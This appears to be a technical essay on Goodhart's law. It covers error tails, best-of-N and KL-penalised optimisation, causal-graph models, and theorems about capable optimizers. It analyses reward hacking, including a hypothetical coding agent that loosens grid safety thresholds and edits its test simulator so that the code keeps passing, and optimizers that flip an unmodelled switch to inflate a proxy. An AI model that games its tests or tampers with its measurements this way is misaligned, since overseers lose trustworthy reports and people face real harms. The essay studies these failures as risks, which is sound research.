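In the economic models, noise in a measure matters only if the agent dislikes risk. But when someone selects on the measure, noise can determine whether a very high score is evidence of a high true value. For selection, the chance of an extreme error matters more than the typical size of an error.

Take a downstream proxy with the simplest possible equation,

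M = G + ξ

where G is standard normal and the error ξ is independent of it. The graph is G → M, whatever distribution ξ has. The table gives the average goal at a given proxy value, E[G | M = m], for three errors. The first is standard normal. The second is double-exponential, with a density proportional to e^(−|x|). The third follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but has tails that shrink only as fast as 1/x⁴.

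| Proxy, m | Normal error | Double-exponential error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With normal error, the average goal is m/2, which rises without limit as m increases. With double-exponential error it levels off at 1, and with Student's t error it rises to about 1 and then falls back towards 0, the population average. The larger variances of the second and third errors (2 and 3) don't explain the difference, because normal error with variance 3 gives m/4, which also rises without limit.

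The pattern follows from Tweedie's formula, which *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes as a way to correct genetic effects that look large because researchers picked out the largest. When G is standard normal, the formula implies

E[G | M = m] = −d/dm log p(m)

where p is the density of the proxy. If p falls like e^(−m²/4), the right-hand side is m/2. If p falls like e^(−m), it is 1, and if p falls like 1/m⁴, it is 4/m.

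Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, define an error as heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) P(ξ > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

In words, the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Of the three errors, only Student's t meets this definition. A Student's t error near 20 is only about 15 times rarer than one near 10, while a standard normal goal near 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than one near 0. So when M is 20, the most likely explanation is an ordinary goal and a huge error.

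Statisticians often want this behaviour. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace the idea to Bruno de Finetti, who argued in 1961 that anyone who assumes heavy-tailed errors will disregard a wild observation. They also show that if the error multiplies the goal rather than adding to it, an extreme reading still carries some information about the goal. Suppose that G is 1 or 2 with equal probability, M = Gξ, and the chance that ξ exceeds a large x is proportional to 1/x². Extreme readings then come from G = 2 four times as often as from G = 1, so the average goal among them is 1.8, compared with 1.5 overall.

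### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, compute the correlation between M and G among the top share α of cases ranked by M, then let α shrink. Goodhart's law is *weak* if the correlation goes to zero, in which case they describe further optimization as useless, and *strong* if it turns negative, so that further optimization does harm. Their main result is that when the error is independent of the goal, the tail of the error largely determines which of these happens.

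In their simplest case, G is uniform between 0 and 1 and ξ is exponential. If the chance that ξ exceeds x is e^(−2x), the correlation between M and G is one half. Once the threshold for M is above 1, a case with G = g passes with probability proportional to e^(2g). Raising the threshold further selects cases with larger errors but doesn't change the distribution of G among them, so the average of G stays at 0.66.

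They then replace the exponential with a power law. Suppose the chance that ξ exceeds x is (0.1/x)⁴ for x above 0.1. The errors are now so small that M and G have a correlation of 0.99.

| Threshold for M | Share selected | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 30 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 3,900 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 in 34,000 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 in 81 million | 0.54 |

The correlation turns negative because, with power-law errors, cases that need a larger error to reach the threshold also overshoot it by more on average. At a threshold of 2, a case with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 2 and overshoots by 0.67 on average. A case with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 1 and overshoots by 0.33 on average. The highest scores in the selected group therefore tend to belong to cases with lower goal values.

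El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the overall correlation. The threshold here is 16 per cent, although the best share is about 5 per cent.

The "weak" category also includes normal error, for which "useless" is a poor description. If G and ξ are both standard normal, the correlation falls from 0.71 overall to 0.30 in the top 1% of cases by M and 0.19 in the top millionth, but the average value of G rises from 0 to 1.9 and then to 3.5. The correlation falls because the selected cases all have similar values of M, so differences in M explain little of the variation in G.

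### When the error depends on the goal

If the error is independent of the goal G, selecting cases with a high M can't bring their average G below the population average, because a higher G never makes a case less likely to be selected. Kwa and colleagues call a return to the population average "catastrophic Goodhart", though this return only removes the gain from selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and add a "benign" case, in which optimization stays useful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) explains that this happens because the goal has a heavier tail than the error. Swapping the two distributions in the Student's t example gives such a case. With a Student's t goal and normal error, the goal averages 19.8 when the proxy is 20, because a huge score now almost always reflects a huge goal.

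Majka and El-Mhamdi's main negative result, in which the goal falls towards its minimum, combines a light-tailed goal with heavy-tailed error. A simple case of the same kind has an exponential goal with mean 1 and an error whose tail is heaviest when the goal is low:

P(ξ > x | G = g) = 1/x^(3+g) for x above 1.

For a high threshold m, the average goal among the selected cases is approximately

1/(1 + ln m).

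This is 0.18 for a threshold of 100 and 0.07 for a threshold of a million. Picking at random would have given 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the loss can be unlimited. In their example, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse, and the goal has no minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed. This is true if the two are jointly normal, because E[G | M = m] is then still a straight line, but it can't hold for every form of dependence. Kwa and colleagues give an example with a standard normal goal, in which the error is normal with variance 4 if G lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all the very high scores come from cases with G between −1 and 1, since only those have errors.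 Kwa and colleagues state that the average goal tends to 0 as the score rises. It actually tends to 1, because cases with G near 1 need a smaller error to reach a given high score. The counterexample still works, since the average goal no longer rises without limit.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the goal is bounded and the error is normal with a spread that depends on the goal, then as N grows, the goal value of the chosen answer tends to the value where the error varies most. If the error varies most for the worst answers, best-of-N ends up choosing them. In one simulation, the average goal value fell by 1.94 standard deviations from its peak, to below the level of random choice.

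The same thing can happen when answers are simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume normal scores with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with the number of answers and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

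n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1.25, n* is about 7.

### Finding the turning point

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require knowing the tail of the error's distribution, which in turn requires knowing the true goal. They regard strong Goodhart as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimize such systems.

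The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. Avoiding strong Goodhart doesn't always require an error with a thinner tail than the goal's, as Maier and colleagues claim it does. For example, a goal between 0 and 1 has no tail, yet with independent normal error the average goal still approaches 1 as selection gets harsher. Also, not knowing which kind of tail an error has doesn't make the worst kind the most likely.

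The measurements so far are fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, so they suspect that the overoptimization Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depended on quality. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on answers whose correctness they could check. Failures in the tail were rare and occurred only in code generation. Withholding information from the reward model could cause such a failure in other tasks. When one model saw mathematical answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at 4 answers per question and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

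Such tests provide little evidence about stronger selection. The result of choosing the best of N answers depends mostly on the top 1/N of scores. A defect confined to the top millionth changes the result of choosing among 100 answers by at most 0.01 per cent of the goal's range, but it can largely determine the result of choosing among ten million. Gui and colleagues simulated Student's t error with 30 degrees of freedom and found no decline up to 512 answers, although in theory one must eventually occur. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

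### When the optimizer can act on the error

The results on weak, strong and benign Goodhart concern selection on a high proxy value. If the optimizer can set the error directly, the relevant quantity is instead

E[G | do(ξ = e)] = E[G].

The result no longer depends on the error's tail, so a thin tail offers no protection. With standard normal goal and error, a selector would have to search about a trillion cases to find one with M above 10, and the goal in that case would average about 5. An optimizer that can add 10 to the error gets there immediately, with an average goal of 0. If adding to the error takes effort away from the goal, the result can be worse than doing nothing, even if the original error was independent of the goal.

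Training a language model falls somewhere between the two. Developers usually penalize the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to each answer. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may fail to restrain a model if rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose that the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. A model that learns to produce rewards above a million in 10 of every million answers raises its average reward by more than 10. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.0003, and its other answers need not improve.

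*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards (2026)* shows that best-of-n selection avoids this severe form of failure for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones, because the proxy can rise no faster than a power of log n. This bound doesn't guarantee any gain in the goal.

A bounded reward would prevent the failure in training, as Kwa and colleagues point out, but it could introduce another. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses. Rescaling the scores without changing their order also does not affect best-of-N selection, because the same answer still ranks first.

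Selection and action can also combine. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to like whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose the recommender underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test scores and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but true satisfaction was 56,539 for the best version and 986 for the version with the highest test score. The designers only selected an algorithm, but that algorithm then changed the user, so the measurement error depended on which one they chose.

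### Arrows that saturate or reverse

A proxy that really causes the goal can disappoint without any measurement error, if the effect changes outside the range that people have observed. (In Mateusz's scheme, this is an error about a function.) Suppose that

G = 3(1 − e^(−M/3)) + U

and that M has always been between 0 and 1. Over that range, a straight line with slope 0.85 stays within 0.04 of the true curve, so ordinary noise would hide the difference. The line predicts that setting M to 10 will raise G by 8.5, but the actual gain is 2.9. At 30 the line predicts 25.5, and the gain is 3.0.

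Saturation alone only wastes effort. But if each unit of M also reduces the goal by 0.1 units, the net gain peaks at about 2.0 when M is 6.9 and disappears by M = 30. A designer who left this reduction out of the model would see an arrow whose effect was positive at first and then turned negative.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found reversals in small simulated environments where the agent changed its behaviour instead of selecting from a noisy sample. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they gradually increased the pressure to maximize an imperfect proxy. In their explanation, the achievable policies form a solid with flat faces, and the agent moves along its surface in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. At first this usually raises the true reward too, but when the agent reaches an edge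 it has to turn, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

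## Optimizers that change the causal structure

When a causal effect saturates, anyone who pushes the cause far enough gains little more. Windmill builders have a different problem, because each windmill slows the wind that the others need. Manheim and Garrabrant give this as a simple example of causal Goodhart. With invented numbers, suppose that a valley has an average wind speed of 10 metres per second and that each windmill lowers the speed throughout the valley by 0.1 metres per second. The power in wind grows with the cube of its speed, so let each windmill's output be the speed cubed.

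| Windmills | Wind speed | Output the survey predicts | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 970 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 25,000 | 10,547 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 50,000 | 6,250 |

Output peaks at 25 mills, although the survey data would justify adding mills indefinitely. The survey was accurate, but it covered a valley without windmills, so it contained no information about an arrow from the number of mills to the wind. The rest of the builders' graph still holds. For example, a stormy week adds as much wind as it used to.

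### A switch that nobody has used

An action can also disable an arrow that the designer was relying on. Let

M = (1 − S)G + Sk

where S is a switch that can take any value from 0 to 1 and k is a constant. In all past data S is 0, so M equals G. Anyone who learns a graph from these data will draw a single arrow, G → M, and an experiment that raised G and recorded M would confirm it. The full graph is G → M ← S. If G has always been between 0 and 10 and k is 100, an optimizer that finds the switch can set S to 1 and get M = 100, whatever G is.

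The switch does more damage than a cause that adds to the proxy. A student who has seen leaked exam questions still gets a higher mark by studying, because the two effects add. With the switch, a unit of G adds only 1 − S units to M, so raising G has no effect on M once S is 1. An optimizer that used to raise G to increase M then has no reason even to maintain G.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a more realistic case. A coding agent maintains the software that runs an electricity grid, and its proxy depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the code keeps passing, which means the test results no longer reflect the quality of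 the code. The proxy still looks good, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely.

### Did the graph change?

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim writes that the regulator's action "may actually change the causal structure". Mateusz thinks this is impossible in a strict sense, because intervening on the nodes of a causal diagram cannot change the diagram.

Mateusz's claim holds even though do(M = m) deletes every arrow into M, because a structural causal model already contains what one needs to work out the result of that deletion. A model that was right before the intervention is therefore still right afterwards. The equation that includes S holds whether S is 0 or 1, and only the shorter equation, M = G, fails, because it leaves out S. This is Mateusz's non-interference failure, in which the action also has effects through side channels that the graph omits.

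Manheim's own example supports this reading. Someone removes birds because they eat crops, without considering that the birds also eat other pests. The path from birds through pests to crops existed from the start, and removing the birds only made its effect visible.

Mateusz is right about what a causal model is, but the diagnosis is easiest to make after the failure. Somebody can usually find a variable that would have predicted what went wrong, but a designer needs that variable beforehand. Marklund and colleagues similarly argue that people can typically patch a reward function against any one failure they have identified, but that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. Even a complete list might not be enough. Twenty on–off switches have more than a million joint settings, but past data cover only one of them if nobody has ever touched the switches.

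Telling the agent to be cautious may not help either. An agent that tries to minimize its impact has to estimate it, and Manheim notes that it will do so with the same imperfect causal model it uses to choose its actions. If the model doesn't include S, the agent will predict no side effects from flipping it. This argument is weaker when the agent flips the switch on purpose, because its model must then include S even if the designer's doesn't. The designer could ask the agent to explain how its plan will raise M, but people would need to understand the domain to check the explanation, and a commenter on Manheim's post points out that they often don't.

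Still, a designer doesn't have to name every switch. Making the test files read-only blocks every way of editing them, including ways nobody has thought of. The designer then assumes, as the tampering models do when they omit an arrow, that no path leads from the agent to the measuring process. This assumption is easier to inspect than an open-ended list, though a single overlooked path makes it false. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent with ten permitted actions than for one that can run any program it writes.

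### Nodes for the mechanisms

A designer who can't list the switches can still draw a node for whatever determines how the proxy depends on its causes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) gives each ordinary variable V a mechanism node, Ṽ, which specifies how V depends on its parents. In the switch example, M̃ is "M = G" in past data and "M = k" once the switch is on. The single node M̃ can represent any change to the equation for M, including changes nobody anticipated.

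Kenton and colleagues use these nodes to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and going left 30 per cent. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, a mouse that learns from repeated trials will start going left, so the graph has an arrow from the mechanism for finding cheese to the mechanism for the mouse's decision. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt when the pipe gets wider.

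Their procedure for finding out what an agent values can also distinguish an agent that pursues the proxy M from one that pursues the goal G. The experimenter first cuts the link between the two, so that M no longer responds to G, and lets the agent learn this. The experimenter then changes how the agent's actions affect G. An agent that values only M will not react, but one that values G for its own sake will change its policy. With most reinforcement learning systems, this test would require retraining, because the finished policy is frozen and only the training process adapts.

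Mechanism nodes also reveal an ambiguity in the recommender whose reward was predicted clicks. If its designers fit the predictor to clicks from past users, a change in how opinions respond to posts would change the predictor and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues argue that one can interpret this as goal-directed influence on users, even though the ordinary diagram has no path from the posts through opinions to the reward. They conclude that the graphical test for incentives is reliable only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

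An agent that flips a switch is hard to fit into this framework. The graphs allow arrows between ordinary variables, between mechanisms, and from each mechanism to its own variable, but not from an ordinary variable to a mechanism. A single decision therefore can't change M̃. A modeller could add S as an ordinary variable, but then someone has to know about S. The modeller could instead draw an arrow to M̃ from the decision's mechanism, which represents the agent's whole policy. But that arrow leads into the mechanism of a non-decision variable, which makes the test for incentives unreliable.

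The method also needs a fixed list of variables, and the list can change the answer. If the variable that an agent values is missing, the method labels that variable's parents as the agent's utilities instead. For example, if a modeller includes G but leaves out M, and S is still 0, an agent that wants only a high score will look like one that wants what the score measures.

### Different graphs for different contexts

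Another option is to keep several graphs and add a context variable that determines which one applies. The "regime indicators" of earlier work on causality can play this role, and Kenton and colleagues note that their mechanism nodes roughly correspond to them. For the switch, the graph has an arrow from G to M when S = 0 but not when S = 1. This is more informative than the combined graph, which always includes the arrow even though it sometimes has no effect.

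An optimizer can also change the context merely by raising the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant model a change of regime as

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

With x = 0, y = −5 and a = 10, raising M from 10 to 11 lowers G from 10 to 6. Someone who knows about the threshold can represent it easily, but data from below it contain no sign of it. This approach therefore needs a list of contexts as well as variables.

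### Feedback and matching

The talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* treats optimizing a surrogate as feedback control, like that of the Watt governor. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives a full causal model of the governor and introduces it with a simpler system, a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open.

Let D be the depth of the water and K the size of the drain. In a simplified version, the outflow is K × D, and the depth changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow. With an inflow of 6 and K = 2, the depth settles at 3. Widening the drain to K = 3 raises the outflow to 9 at first. The depth then falls to 2, and the outflow returns to 6. The size of the drain therefore affects the outflow in the short run, but in the long run the outflow depends only on the inflow.

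Weinberger's long-run graph is

inflow → outflow → pressure → depth

with another arrow from the drain to the pressure. According to this graph, changing the depth should have no effect on the outflow. But suppose that someone uses a second hose to hold the depth at 3 after widening the drain. The outflow then stays at 9 and no longer matches the flow from the tap.

This case challenges the view that a graph that fails is always missing a node. The long-run graph already includes the depth, yet it fails when someone intervenes on the depth. A defender of the view could correctly reply that adding the rate at which the depth changes gives the right prediction, but this requires modelling the system at another timescale, which is a bigger change than adding an overlooked switch. Weinberger concludes that some causal relationships hold only as long as nobody intervenes on certain variables.

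The Watt governor depends on a relationship of this kind. It spins with a steam engine, and when the engine speeds up, the governor's arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. This makes the supply of steam match the load. The engine's speed keeps changing as long as the two differ, so it can settle only when they are equal. Weinberger points out that the engine settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load, although the governor is usually said to keep the speed constant.

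Suppose that the valve supplies

50 − 5(ω − 100)

units of steam when the engine's speed is ω. With a load of 50, the engine runs at a speed of 100. If the load rises to 60, the engine slows to 98 and gets 60 units of steam. If a second motor held the speed at exactly 100, the supply would stay at 50 and stop responding to the load.

According to the talk, a surrogate should be judged by whether its gains match those of its target, rather than by correlation. An optimizer proposes changes that improve M in the hope that G will improve too, and optimization stops being useful when the gains no longer match. In the switch example, M and G are perfectly correlated until the optimizer sets S to 1. That change raises M by 100 − G and leaves G unchanged, so comparing the gains from that one step is enough to reveal the mismatch.

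However, somebody has to measure G to notice that M has stopped tracking it. In the engine, a mismatch between steam and load changes the speed, which automatically corrects the steam supply. There may be no such correction when M stops tracking G.

Feedback can also explain why a proxy improves for a while and then returns to its old value. In Weinberger's example, adding a lane to a busy highway makes driving easier, which attracts more traffic until the highway is congested again. Planners who checked congestion only in the first weeks would conclude that the lane had worked. Weinberger notes that urban planners prefer measures that reduce demand, such as congestion pricing.

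Dynamic causal models still need a fixed list of variables, and the modeller must decide which of them the rest of the system doesn't affect. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) studies how to replace a fast feedback loop with a simpler summary, with error terms for what reaches a slower layer of the system. This could help a designer choose a timescale for known variables, but it wouldn't reveal an unknown switch.

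### When the goal stops being well defined

All these extensions assume that G keeps its meaning. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use a variable only if it is clear how to measure it and how to intervene on it, because its causal relationships are otherwise ill-defined. The variable's possible values should also cover every outcome that can occur.

A strong optimizer may produce outcomes where these conditions fail. Suppose a company's goal is customer satisfaction, and its sales agent finds it easiest to sell to other software agents. The company must decide whether software can be a satisfied customer. Until it does, E[G | do(M = m)] is undefined, and nobody can calculate how far the outcome falls short of the goal.

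Adding a mechanism node for G doesn't solve this. The node can represent a change in what makes customers satisfied, but not a change in what counts as a satisfied customer. A context variable has the same limitation, and a feedback model can't match gains in M to gains in G if G is undefined. The company could choose a definition of G at the start and keep it, much as current-reward-function optimization uses today's reward function to evaluate future outcomes. G would then always have a value, but the company might no longer care about it.

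### A theorem about capable optimizers

Marklund and colleagues analyze capable optimizers without using a causal graph. Their model consists of outcomes, policies, and the probability that each policy leads to each outcome. An outcome can be a complete history, so the model needs no separate node for a switch. In this report's notation, G assigns each outcome a true value between −1 and 1, and M assigns it a proxy value. Designers choose M before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns these probabilities exactly and picks the policy with the highest expected M.

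Marklund and colleagues call M a *consequentialist* objective because it depends only on outcomes. The theorem does not cover objectives that score actions directly, for instance by how closely they imitate a person's.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best average G that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the goal. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there. The second is the best average G that a capable agent can achieve by maximizing a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They assume that the second baseline is much lower than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between the two.

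Let q be the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of G at that baseline. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and let p be the largest of these probabilities. The theorem states that if the agent's average G is at least v, then

I(G; M) ≥ (1/p) [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

where I(G; M) is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the goal. If M contains less than this, the result is catastrophic.

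The factor 1/p appears because the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The proxy therefore has to rank enough acceptable outcomes near the top that the agent can reach one of them, and identifying each acceptable outcome takes information.

Marklund and colleagues also work through a simple case where every outcome is either safe (G = 1) or unsafe (G = 0). In this case, q can be the probability that an outcome is safe. If q is 1 in 1,024, v is ½ and p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits.

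That is only half a megabyte. The bound depends on the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, not on the length of its full description. If one outcome in 1,024 is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits, however long the description is. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for the coding agent by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe.

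Such rarity is conceivable if an outcome is a raw record of everything the agent observes, because most possible records would be gibberish. Designers could then exclude nearly all of them with a short rule, such as requiring records to look like normal operation. The theorem excludes such a rule by assuming that the true values of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning that one outcome is terrible provides no information about another that is almost the same. The theorem also assumes that the set of things the agent could bring about is independent of what is good.

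A second theorem lets outcomes form known groups, with the same true value throughout each group. Marklund and colleagues argue that such grouping is unlikely to make the problem manageable. They consider a deterministic environment, where the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. If instead a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the agent can reach at least one with probability 0.63, and the factor 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. The theorems give precise conditions for catastrophe, but the case that real proxies meet them is much weaker.

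Designers can also avoid the theorem's setting by continuing to update M while the agent works. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting designers give feedback on what they see and the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Like a governor, this could supply the correction that a proxy lacks, as long as the agent doesn't interfere with the feedback.

Their last theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited capability. The default is to pick at random among the best policies available without any information. The agent chooses probabilities for its policies to maximize λ times the expected proxy, minus the KL divergence from the default. A larger λ means stronger optimization. However few bits the designers can provide, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which average G exceeds the first baseline. The theorem assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and that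 the policies the default picks from sometimes differ in how good they really are.

To illustrate with the switch, suppose the default covers a million policies. Half do useful work (G = 1), and all but one of the rest achieve nothing (G = 0). For these policies, M equals G. The remaining policy flips the switch, which gives M = k = 10 but does harm (G = −1). With this default, the agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to e^(λM).

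| Optimization strength, λ | Chance of flipping the switch | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 54% | −0.17 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.98 |

The proxy is useful under moderate optimization, even though the worst policy scores highest on it. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable strength exists for some proxy, and designers still have to find it. In this example, the safe range depends on k and on how rare the switch is among the policies, and designers can't learn either from data with S = 0. If k were 100 instead of 10, the agent would flip the switch about three quarters of the time at λ = 0.15.
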